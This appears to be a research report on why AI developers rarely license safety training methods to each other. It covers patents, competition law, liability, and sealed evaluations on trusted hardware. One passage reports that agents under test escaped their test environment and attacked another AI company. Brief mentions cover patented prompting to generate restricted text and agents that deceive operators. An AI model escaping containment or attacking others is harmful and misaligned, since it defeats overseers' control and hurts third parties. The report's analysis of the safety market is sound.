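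The Federal Circuit took the same approach in March 2026, in a case about Columbia University's patents on detecting malicious software. Columbia relied on improvements that its claims did not require, so the court found the claims abstract at the first step of the eligibility test and sent the case back for the second. Donner (2026), in *Patent Ruling Shows Concrete Tech Solution Key To Eligibility*, is more hopeful for patent owners, concluding from *Ceiva v. Amazon*, also decided in 2026, that software remains eligible when the claims set out a concrete technical solution and not just the desired result. By contrast, the court held in *In re McFadden* that better calculations on a standard computer were still abstract, according to Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use*.

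On 16 November the Supreme Court turned down two more petitions about patent eligibility (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). Four days later, Davis (2026) wrote in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles* that lawyers saw better prospects for AI patents but still found it hard to persuade the USPTO. A has a reasonable chance of getting step 5 past an examiner, but a court could still find the patent invalid when A tries to enforce it.

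### The bar from earlier papers

An eligible method must also be new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Examiners compare it with prior art, which is earlier public knowledge, including research papers and patents. AI researchers have published so much that prior art could be a serious obstacle for A.

OpenAI published much of its early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a report by a commercial patent analyst, notes that this prevents anyone, including OpenAI, from patenting what it disclosed. Steps 1 to 4 of A's claim are similar to this method, except that a model does the judging, and researchers have published versions of that too. Step 5 is less common, but researchers have long studied ways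 to stop models from forgetting earlier training, and an examiner could say that applying one of them to refusals was obvious.

A might therefore have to claim a more specific rule for choosing the limits in step 5. It should also file before publishing a paper. In the United States, inventors can file up to a year after their own publication, but in Europe their own paper normally counts against them at once.

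OpenAI's work on content moderation shows how closely a patent filing can resemble a paper. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to find sexual, hateful, violent and other unwanted material, including the labelling instructions, quality control and a process for finding rare examples to add to the training data. OpenAI also filed a patent application, published in 2024 as US2024362421A1, on a classifier for much the same material. PatentVest describes the application's method as repeatedly cleaning the training data and retraining until the results stabilise.

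Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so OpenAI probably filed this one between mid-2022 and mid-2023. The paper came out in August 2022, so it may fall within the American grace period. If OpenAI filed after the paper appeared, it may have lost the chance to patent the same method in Europe.

Other companies' earlier work can also be an obstacle to a patent. IP Author reproduces a 2026 examination record in which an applicant sought to patent a way of prompting language models to generate restricted text. The applicant argued that an earlier document by Werner did not describe this, but the examiner was not persuaded.

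### Designing around the claim

Suppose A gets a patent on all five steps. B infringes only if it performs every one of them, or something so similar that a court treats it as equivalent. B can therefore read A's patent and look for a step to replace.

Step 5 would be fairly easy to replace. B could mix refusal examples into all its later training, or repeat the refusal training at the end. Either might preserve the refusals without B measuring which parameters matter for them. If these substitutes work almost as well, B would pay very little for a licence.

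One of OpenAI's patents shows how much a single claim can require. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* quotes a claim from it on generating and editing text. The process must start from an empty prompt, use one of two named settings that control how the model chooses words, replace part of the output after new instructions, and include further training of the model. A competitor whose editing tool works only on existing documents would avoid this claim, although it might infringe a different one.

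A can write a broader claim by leaving out details, but those details help make the method eligible and new. A claim to the first four steps alone would cover what many developers do, but it probably would not survive in court. A claim that specified exactly how to choose the limits in step 5 would have a better chance, but B could avoid it by choosing its limits differently.

A might do better by licensing the patent together with know-how, as in Arora's contract. But that would fail if B could get most of the benefit by designing around the claim.

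### Proving what happened in training

Suppose instead that B uses all five steps. A can question B's released model and find that it refuses dangerous requests. If B offers further training as a service, A can pay for it and check whether the refusals survive. But mixing refusal examples into later training could produce the same behaviour. The evidence that B limited changes to particular parameters is in B's private code and training records.

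Under patent law, unlike trade secret law, A doesn't have to show that B got the idea from A. Under both, though, A needs some evidence of what B did before a court will order B to hand over its records. That evidence might come from a technical paper or a former employee.

The difficulty of proving infringement also lowers the price of a licence. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A could prove infringement, and that damages would equal the licence fee. Even if a court tripled the damages, as it can for deliberate infringement, B would expect to pay only 60% of the fee, apart from legal costs and the risk of an order to stop using the model.

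PatentVest similarly says that OpenAI patents features that competitors can see and copy, and keeps secret what they cannot see. A patent on a filter that displays a warning to users is easier to enforce than one on a training method. A US patent on a training method also generally covers only training done in the United States, so B might avoid it by training in a country where A has no patent.

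The table compares three versions of A's claim.

| What A claims | Likely validity | B's chance of avoiding it | Evidence A would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 | Poor, because the method is generic and close to published work | Low | General facts about how B trains refusals |
| All five steps | Uncertain, with a better case for eligibility than for novelty | High, by preserving refusals another way | Records showing that B protected particular parameters |
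| All five steps with A's exact rule for setting the limits | Best | Highest, by changing the rule | Detailed code or training logs |

### The wait for protection

A can show B the method as soon as it files a patent application, but it cannot sue B for infringement until the patent office grants the patent. IPKat reports that getting a grant can take three to five years, although OpenAI got some of its patents in as little as nine or ten months by requesting an accelerated grant.

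Patent delays matter more when methods go out of date quickly. Suppose better methods halve a method's value each year. After ten months, 56% of its value remains. The average wait for allowance in the study by Gans and colleagues was 32 months, by which time 16% would remain. A fast patent could still support a useful licence, but a slow one might cover a method that nobody wants any more.

Once the application is public, typically after 18 months, every competitor can read the method. If the patent office later rejects the claims, A will have disclosed the method without getting a patent. In the United States, A can ask the office to publish the application only if it grants the patent, provided that A does not seek patents abroad. But B will still know the method if A showed it during their talks.

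### What developers have patented

PatentVest counted 69 patent families belonging to OpenAI in July 2026. A patent family is normally a group of filings on the same invention, but PatentVest estimates that these 69 cover only 34 to 36 distinct inventions because OpenAI files some inventions in several ways. OpenAI filed 49 of the 69 itself. It acquired 16 with the chip start-up Rain Neuromorphics and four with the database company Rockset.

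The report found no patent on a model's architecture, initial training or alignment (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends), but it put six filings in a category for training, scaling and safety.

| Filing | Subject, according to PatentVest | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|
| US12079587B1 | Speech recognition and translation | None apparent |
| US12073299B2 | Turning text and code into numbers for search | None apparent |
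| US12387007B2 | Removing personal information from text | Protects privacy |
| US12406207B2 | Building customised assistants, with an automatic policy check before release | Screens assistants made by users |
| US2024362421A1 | Detecting sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm material | Moderates content |
| US2025348482A1 | Training a small, fast model to answer web searches | None apparent |

Three of the six therefore describe safety techniques in a broad sense. The privacy patent describes using a large model to teach a smaller one which names and details to remove. The moderation application comes closest to something a developer might license as a safety tool. Neither concerns training a general-purpose model to refuse dangerous requests or report its work honestly.

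PatentVest based its summaries mostly on the descriptions in the patents, which are usually broader than the claims. For example, the policy check in the patent on customised assistants might be an optional feature that no claim protects. The legal reach of all three filings depends on the wording of their claims, so it can't be determined from the summaries alone.

Safety features also appear elsewhere in OpenAI's portfolio. Its filings on AI agents that operate a computer describe a layer that reads the agent's planned actions and blocks any that look dangerous. The text-editing claim that IPKat quotes, from a granted patent, requires "aligning the language model based on the output text using machine learning". The claim covers this step only as part of a method for generating and editing text, so another developer could align its models without infringing it.

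A company can patent a safety tool without trying to sell it to competitors. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, OpenAI offered developers free use of its moderation classifier to check material generated through its own API. It also released a dataset for testing such classifiers. OpenAI did not support using the service to monitor other traffic, so a competitor could not simply adopt it to protect its own model.

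Anthropic owned about 17 patent families in July 2026 but had originally filed only about one of them, according to PatentVest. That one, US12387036B1, covers an agent that operates software through its interface. The patent is mainly about a product feature, though such an agent may need safeguards. Anthropic acquired nearly all the other families, and patent records name IBM as an owner of the oldest.

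PatentVest concludes from these two companies that leading AI developers patent products and leave the science unpatented. Google is at least a partial exception, since DeepMind's application in *Desjardins* concerned a training method for preserving a model's old abilities. The method was not specific to safety, but it might also preserve refusals. Google has many more patents than OpenAI or Anthropic, so this one application is weak evidence of how many of Google's patents cover safety methods.

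The counts are also out of date. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so most applications that developers filed after the middle of 2025 were still secret in early December 2026. These may include applications from OpenAI or Anthropic for patents on alignment methods.

### OpenAI's promise not to sue

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promised to use its patents only for defence. The promise applies as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

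Taken at face value, the promise would let other developers use OpenAI's patented safety tools without paying. That would help the tools spread, but OpenAI would give up the power to exclude others, which lets a patent owner charge for an idea. OpenAI could still sell unpatented knowledge about how to use the tools.

OpenAI had made the promise by October 2024, when the patent law firm MBHB attacked it. The firm's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues that the exception for harm is so broad that it could include competing with OpenAI or even criticising the company. If B used a patented OpenAI classifier to make its own model more attractive, OpenAI might lose customers and call that harm.

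MBHB also objects that a statement on a website is not a contract. OpenAI could change or withdraw it, and a company that bought the patents would probably not have to honour it. MBHB also says the statement would give B no defence if OpenAI sued. That may be too strong, since American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a patent when the owner misled the defendant into believing it would not be sued. But B would have to show that it reasonably relied on the promise, and the exception for harm would make that difficult. B would be safer getting a signed licence before building a patented method into an expensive model.

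## Would developers trade if the paradox were solved?

Solving the paradox would let developer B learn what developer A's method is worth without being able to take it. The two might still not trade, because A might want more for the method than it is worth to B. Selling know-how to a competitor makes that competitor stronger, so the price has to cover the profit the seller loses as a result. Competition law, the fear of lawsuits and A's interest in B's safety could also affect a sale.

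### When selling to a competitor pays

A sale can leave both companies better off only if

*G* > *L* + *T*

where *G* is what B gains from the method, *L* is the profit A loses because B has become a stronger competitor, and *T* is the cost of the transfer, including engineers' time and lawyers' fees. A won't accept less than *L* + *T*, and B won't pay more than *G*. Economists call the loss *L* rent dissipation, because competition eats away the extra profit, or rent, that A earned by having something its competitors lacked.

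Suppose banks let an AI agent work on their accounts unsupervised only if it reports its work honestly, and only developer A has a method for making its agents do so. In this example, with invented figures, A earns $100 million from banks and developer B earns nothing. If both had the method, they would compete on price and earn $35 million each. B would pay up to $35 million for the method, but selling it would cost A $65 million in earnings. No price suits both companies, even if the transfer is free and B has already studied the method in full. The banks would gain from lower prices, but they have no part in the negotiation.

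Now suppose that five developers want the banks' business and four of them, including A, already have methods that satisfy the banks. Each of the four earns 20, and B earns 1. If B gets A's method, all five earn 16. B gains 15, A loses 4 and the transfer costs 2, so both A and B would gain at any price between 6 and 15. The other three developers lose 12 between them, which leaves the five companies 3 worse off in total, but A and B have no reason to take that into account.

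Ashish Arora and Andrea Fosfuri (2003) modelled this situation in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, with several companies that own competing technologies and also sell products. A company that grants a licence keeps the whole fee but bears only part of the damage to profits, so companies grant licences that are bad for them as a group. Similarly, developer C might sell B a method before A does. A would then lose the 4 without earning a fee, so if A is sure that C will sell, it should accept any fee above the transfer cost of 2.

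Arora and Fosfuri expect companies with a small share of the product market to license more, since they have fewer sales to lose. They also expect more licensing when customers see little difference between companies' products, because a stronger competitor then takes sales from all of them rather than mainly from the licensor. Their example is BP's chemicals business, which licensed widely in polyethylene, where its market share was small, but much more selectively in acetic acid, where its share was large. In *The Licensing Dilemma*, Fosfuri (2006) similarly found that, among large chemical companies, those with larger market shares licensed less.

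Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and each has a lot of business to lose, so many possible sales between them may look like the first example. A specialist safety firm with no general-purpose model of its own has no such business to lose. This may be one reason specialists sell safety tools while leading developers don't sell each other training methods.

A could try to reduce its loss by charging B a royalty on every task B's agents perform for a bank. That would raise B's costs, so B would not cut its prices as far. If B also reached some banks that A could not, the two might earn 105 together, and a deal would become possible. But the banks would lose most of the benefit of competition, and competition authorities might investigate the deal.

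### Methods that also improve the product

How much A loses depends on what the method does for B's customers. Many safety methods also make a model more useful, the best-known example being reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make models more helpful, truthful and harmless. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

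B's gain can therefore be split into two parts. Write *v* for the harm B avoids, such as lawsuits and repairs, and *w* for the profit B earns from a more attractive product. If A loses λ dollars for every dollar of *w*, the condition for a sale becomes

*v* > (λ − 1) × *w* + *T*

In the first bank example, *w* is 35 and A loses 65, so *v* must exceed 30 plus the cost of transfer. Suppose the transfer costs 5. If the method also saves B 40 in lawsuits and repairs, B will pay up to 75 and A will accept as little as 70. If it saves only 20, B will pay at most 55, so there is no deal.

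A would probably be more willing to sell a method that stops models from helping with weapons. Few customers choose a model because it refuses such requests, and some may dislike a model that also refuses harmless ones. But B may not pay much for the method, since most of the harm it prevents would fall on the public. The methods A can sell without losing customers may be the ones B has least reason to buy.

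The product explanation predicts that developers will keep quiet about methods that win customers and be more open about the rest. Google DeepMind's embargo on papers it considered strategic fits this prediction. OpenAI's publication of its work on human feedback fits less well, although the company faced much less commercial competition then than it does now. It can also be hard to know in advance whether a method will win customers. A way of keeping an agent from deleting files might look like a narrow precaution until customers start giving the agent more valuable work because of it.

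### Where licensing deals fail

Outside AI, Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and Laurina Zhang (2015) studied why companies and universities fail to license technology. In *Deals Not Done*, they used a survey of licensing professionals and divided the process into three stages: finding a possible partner, starting negotiations and reaching an agreement.

They took their three possible causes from economists who design markets. The first was a lack of market thickness, meaning too few potential buyers and sellers. The second was congestion, meaning frictions that keep parties from considering and completing deals in time. The third was a lack of market safety, meaning that people who reveal what they have and want risk others taking advantage of them.

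Having too few potential partners was associated with failure only in the first stage, when the two sides were still finding each other. Several common bargaining frictions were important, especially in the second stage, while a lack of safety was important only in the last. Universities and companies tended to fail at different stages.

The paradox is mainly a problem of market safety. These results suggest that fear of being exploited stops some deals late in the process, after other obstacles have already stopped many others. OpenAI and Anthropic's abandoned agreement to test each other's models also failed late, at the contracting stage, though it would have traded access to models rather than a technique.

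The survey probably understates the paradox, because it asked professionals about technologies their organisations were trying to license. An engineer who decides an idea is too easy to steal never offers it, so the survey misses it. The results are also correlations, and a negotiator who has lost a deal over price may remember the other side as untrustworthy.

### What competition law restricts

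American competition law could stop developers from trading, or make their lawyers nervous enough to advise against it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

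*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to cooperation between AI developers. Felstead considers limits on output the most interesting problem because they include agreements to pause development when a model turns out to be dangerous. The risk depends on how the pause comes about.

| How developers come to pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
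|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with no agreement | Little |
| They sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability | Considerable, since a court might condemn it without weighing its benefits |
| Each promises the same outside auditor to pause if any developer's model fails a test | Some, though independent tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| A law or regulation requires it | None |

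Two developers would also be in legal trouble if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for safety research, or if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Felstead adds that technical exchanges can be risky if they reveal commercial secrets such as prices or release dates, since companies that know each other's plans may compete less hard.

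He thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation on safety, and he lists exchanging alignment methods among the useful forms, along with joint testing and incident reports. But a company may still avoid cooperating because an investigation would be expensive and embarrassing even if the company won. Private companies and state governments can also sue, so a friendly federal government would not remove the risk.

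*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Those guidelines had described "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm. Companies can still ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, although this takes more work than reading a guideline.

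An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers partial protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act covers the exchange of research information but not agreements to restrict output. A and B could use it if they developed a method together. If A sold B a finished method, it is less clear that they would have a joint venture to register.

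### Exemptions and the carve-out

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, speaking for himself, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for regulation, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

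AI companies have taken different positions on antitrust waivers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, Koenig (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, and cited airlines as an industry whose members help each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* (2026). These positions are easier to reconcile if the waiver is for slowing development and the talks are about standards.

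Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed something narrower, a carve-out that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The loss-of-control category might cover a method for catching an agent that deceives its operators, but it might not cover a method that mainly makes an agent better at reporting ordinary office work.

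The antitrust exemption's fate was still uncertain in early December 2026. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its version of the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators were still preparing a final text in December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes three chip-export measures that congressional leaders had cleared for inclusion, but not the exemption.

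Part of what the senators wanted may already be legal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from competition law when they share signs of a cyber threat or measures to defend against one. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but he would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. The act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and MeriTalk reports that the defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it to 2035.

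### Two-party licences and collective agreements

A licence between two developers usually raises less antitrust concern than an agreement across the industry. If A licenses its method to B, the banks in the first example have two companies to choose from instead of one. The American authorities' 2017 guidelines on licensing intellectual property treat licences as generally good for competition and apply the rule of reason to nearly all of them. But a coordinated slowdown would leave customers with fewer or later products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

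The terms of a licence can still raise competition concerns. B could not safely promise to charge banks a minimum price, stay out of A's other markets or delay its next model. A's royalty would look worse if its main purpose were to keep prices high. The payments for silence in Anton and Yao's model could also raise concerns, since B would be paying to keep a safety method from C.

Sharing a safety method with everyone can weaken the incentive to improve it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's main carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since the 1950s to hold back equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to let each other use their patents on such equipment for free, so none of them could gain much advantage by inventing something better. The government also alleged that they had agreed on when to install the equipment. The carmakers denied wrongdoing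 and settled the case that year.

A one-off licence from A to B would not have this effect. C would still have a reason to invent a better method, and A to stay ahead of B. If five developers agreed to share all future safety methods without payment, their situation would be much closer to the carmakers'.

Competition law does not seem to be the main obstacle to selling a single technique, since developers have already tested each other's models, signed an agreement to share warnings and begun work on common standards. A Mondaq article distinguishes exchanging vulnerabilities and defensive techniques, which resembles ordinary cybersecurity work, from discussing release dates and the pace of development. Company lawyers might be more cautious about a paid licence than about a warning, but the law gives them more reason to be cautious about a joint pause than about either.

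### Liability and the table-saw brake

Liability can make a safety method more valuable to B, because B will pay more to prevent harm if it has to compensate the people its models injure. But liability can also make B reluctant to look at the method. If B examines the method, turns it down and later causes harm that the method would have prevented, an injured person's lawyer can tell the jury that B knew about a safer design.

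Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A's method suits its models, in which case B would gain $5 million after paying A. If the method doesn't suit them, B will decline it, and the record of that decision will add $4 million to the damages B expects to pay. The expected value of looking at the method is then 0.4 × $5 million − 0.6 × $4 million, or −$0.4 million, so B is better off not looking, even if A offers to show it everything for free.

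Buying is also risky, because if B puts the method in its new model, customers may ask why the old one lacked it. American rules of evidence reduce this risk a little, since a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule does not help a company that rejected the repair before the injury. A person harmed by B's model might also sue A for supplying a faulty method. A and B can agree in the licence which of them will pay, but they cannot stop the injured person from suing both.

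SawStop's brake for table saws shows how a safety device can go unlicensed even when the paradox is not the problem. Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, developed it in 1999. The saw runs an electrical signal through the blade and detects the change in the signal when skin touches the blade. A brake then stops the blade in about five thousandths of a second, usually leaving only a nick. Gass applied for patents and demonstrated the device to toolmakers with a hot dog in place of a finger.

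The toolmakers could therefore see that the brake worked, and copying it would have exposed them to a patent lawsuit. Gass did not make saws at the time, so he had no sales to lose by helping them. In 2002 he came close to a deal with Ryobi for a royalty of 3% of the wholesale price, which would rise if most of the industry joined. On a saw that wholesaled for $300, the royalty would have started at $9. Ryobi never completed the agreement, and no other large toolmaker took a licence. SawStop began selling its own saws a few years later.

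SawStop eventually sued the toolmakers, claiming they had agreed among themselves to refuse its licences. According to SawStop, whose account the Fourth Circuit sets out in *SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015), the toolmakers feared that if one company adopted the brake, injured customers would sue the others for not having it. The court let part of the case go ahead, but it ruled only on whether the allegations were plausible. The toolmakers denied them, and SawStop never won a judgment on the claim.

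Toolmakers would have had reason to fear lawsuits. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), the First Circuit upheld a $1.5 million verdict for a man who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw and argued that its design was defective because it lacked this kind of protection. But the toolmakers also had ordinary commercial reasons to decline. They would have had to redesign their saws, and they worried about false alarms. A triggered brake also has to be replaced along with the blade, and the customer bore most of the cost of an injury.

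Gass's difficulty was that his buyers expected to gain too little. He had tried to license his technology to the whole industry, but once SawStop made its own saws, it had sales to protect. When Bosch introduced a competing saw with its own safety system, SawStop enforced its patents, and in 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of the Bosch model.

An AI training method is harder to demonstrate than a saw brake, so the paradox could be a bigger obstacle for A than it was for Gass. But his experience suggests that B might decline even a method it fully understood.

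### Giving methods away

A may also be better off giving its method to B for nothing. An accident at B could lead to new restrictions on every developer, or make customers distrust AI in general. Write *H* for A's benefit from the reduced risk of such an accident. A gains from a free transfer if

*H* > *L* + *T*

Suppose a disaster at B would cost A $20 billion in lost business, and the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year. If A's method cuts that chance to 0.8%, the expected benefit to A is $40 million a year. Suppose also that a stronger B would cost A $10 million a year and the transfer costs $2 million. A then gains $28 million in the first year, even if it charges B nothing.

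B then has little reason to pay. It can refuse any price and wait, because it knows A would rather give the method away than leave B without it. On this view, the reason developers don't sell safety methods may be that the ones worth sharing are already free, which would not be a market failure.

The argument depends on several conditions. First, a failure at B has to harm A. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei, whose company had no part in the incident, cited it when he called on the whole industry to slow down. So an accident at one developer can affect the others. A smaller failure, such as an agent that misreports its work, may just send B's customers to A.

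The method must also do little to help B compete. In the example, A would gain nothing from the gift if a stronger B cost it more than $38 million a year. Developers that want their competitors to be safe may still withhold a method that makes models both safer and more attractive.

Another condition is that B uses the method to reduce risk rather than to move faster. If B responds by giving its agents more dangerous work, the chance of disaster might fall only from 1% to 0.95%. A's benefit would then be $10 million, less than the $12 million the gift costs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can skimp on safety to improve their chance of winning. In the model, the danger grows as the teams become more hostile to one another, because each cares more about stopping the others from winning.

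Finally, A must be able to share the method without helping attackers. Publishing the details of a filter may show attackers how to evade it. A could share the method privately with B, but C and D would not have it unless A repeated the transfer.

In its charter, OpenAI promised more than a free method. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or what counts as close. He adds that OpenAI might lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but helping would probably require an agreement with the competitor, which could raise a problem under the Sherman Act.

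Volvo's three-point seat belt is the usual example of a company giving away a safety invention. Nils Bohlin designed the belt, which held the chest and hips with a single buckle at the side, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959. US patent 3,043,625, granted in 1962, lists Bohlin as the inventor and Volvo as the owner, so Volvo could have charged its American competitors for the design or refused them permission to use it. Volvo says it opened the patent to all carmakers for free. The patent contains no such promise, and the story rests largely on Volvo's own account.

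Volvo was small by world standards, so it had relatively few sales to lose if larger carmakers became safer. It also earned a lasting reputation for safety. An accident in another company's car did Volvo little direct harm, so protecting the whole industry was probably a weaker motive than reputation and a sincere wish to save lives.

A free patent did not bring immediate adoption. Bohlin's 1967 study of about 28,000 accidents found that the belts greatly reduced injuries. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from the start of 1968. Many carmakers had waited for the requirement, even though they could read the design in a public patent and inspect it in any new Volvo. The belt added to the cost of a car, and many drivers did not want to wear one.

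The two devices weaken the case that secrecy alone explains the missing trade. SawStop offered its brake for a fee and Volvo, by its own account, charged nothing for its belt, yet other manufacturers were slow to adopt either design, though both were visible and patented. A developer that gave away a training method might also see slow adoption, because B would still have to use computing power to apply it and might have to accept a slower or less helpful model.

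### Predictions and observations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Information paradox | Trade where a seller can show value without giving the idea away, and little trade elsewhere | Developers sell access to models but not training methods. Toolmakers declined SawStop's brake even though they could see it work and patents protected it. |
| Rent dissipation | Few licences between close competitors with large market shares, and more from outsiders and partners | Specialists sell safety tools, and Microsoft licenses methods from OpenAI, which it partly owns. No licence of a particular technique between leading competitors is public. |
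| Safety methods that improve the product | Secrecy about methods that win customers, and more openness about the rest | Developers give away tests more readily than repairs. But OpenAI published its work on human feedback, which made models more useful. |
| Competition law | Avoidance of joint pauses and commercial secrets, with some caution about technical exchanges | Developers test each other's models, share warnings and discuss standards. OpenAI says its talks need no waiver. |
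| Liability | Reluctance to learn about faults or fixes that a company may not act on | SawStop alleged that toolmakers feared lawsuits. But AI developers invite outside evaluators and publish some of their models' faults. |
| Free supply | Gifts instead of sales, especially of methods that prevent harm to the whole industry | Anthropic gives away Petri, and developers publish safety research. But former employees say that much safety work stays inside the companies. |

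## Can a buyer test a technique without seeing it?

Developer B can sometimes find out whether developer A's training method works without learning what it is. A sealed evaluation is any arrangement in which someone tests an idea for a buyer, who sees it only if the two sides make a deal. If the evaluation works, it solves the valuation problem at the centre of Arrow's paradox. It does not reduce the profit A loses by strengthening a competitor, and it usually can't stop B from passing the method on after buying it.

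### Demonstrations and neutral experts

The simplest sealed evaluation is a demonstration on the buyer's tests. B writes 500 tasks of the kind its models tend to misreport, and A runs them on a model it has trained with the method. B sees the answers but not how A trained the model. Because A sees the tasks, B can't reuse them as a secret test. B also has to trust that the answers came from the method A wants to sell, since A could have edited them by hand.

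The demonstration shows only that the method works on A's model. Testing it on B's model would require A or B to reveal a secret. B could send A its model's weights (its parameters), but these may be the most valuable thing B owns. A could send B the method, but then A would have nothing left to sell. They could instead test the method on a small model that anyone can download, although a method that works on a small model may fail on B's largest one.

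A neutral expert could train B's model with A's method, run B's tests and report the score. Neither company would see the other's secret, but the expert would see both. A and B would have to trust the expert's honesty, skill and computer security, and the expert could not forget the method before advising the next client.

The expert could also hold B's payment in escrow until the test is done. If the method meets the agreed target of cutting B's rate of false reports from 10% to below 5%, the expert sends the money to A and the method to B. Otherwise, the expert returns both. Without escrow, A and B could agree that the test had succeeded and still argue about who should hand over their part first.

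B may worry that A will deliver something other than the method the expert tested. A can prevent this by giving B a hash of the method beforehand. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. B can hash the file it receives and check that the two hashes match. If the secret is short enough to guess, A has to add random text to the file before hashing it, because otherwise B could hash guesses until one matched.

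### Sealed hardware

A computer can do the expert's job if it has a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to run a program on data that even the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. Whenever a sealed session starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the protected memory, so anyone who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

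Encryption would not protect A's method if the program inside the machine sent it straight to B, so the machine also produces an attestation, a signed statement showing which program it is running. The machine calculates a hash of each layer of software as the layer loads, and the chip signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A and B each supply a fresh random number to be included in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. They send their secrets only after checking that the attestation contains their numbers and the hashes they expect.

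To test A's method, the two companies would agree on a program that takes in a method, a model and some tests, and outputs only a score. A would encrypt and send its method, and B would do the same with its model and tests. The program would train the model, test it, report the score and delete everything else. Whoever rents the machine could switch it off but could not look inside.

A's method may consist of code, so part of the program may itself be secret. B then needs to know that the code won't copy B's model out of the machine. Trask and colleagues let each side black out lines of its code if the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data outside, so B can let A's code run without knowing what it calculates.

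A and B no longer have to trust an expert, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software they have checked. They also have to trust that the manufacturer will not conspire with the cloud company that runs the machine. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks that extract secrets from this kind of hardware, either by observing it from outside or by tampering with it. Manufacturers fix many of the flaws, but a fix cannot make a leaked method secret again.

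### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, which makes privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on an early pilot. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the pilot as a small-scale test. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and only five rows of test data, so neither side put a valuable secret at risk.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the speed and cost of a sealed test in *Attestable Audits*. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The sealed machine produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of unsealed processor cores and 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Most of the slowdown came from using ordinary processors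 rather than from the seal. Some graphics chips now have a sealed mode, and Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for Nvidia's H100.

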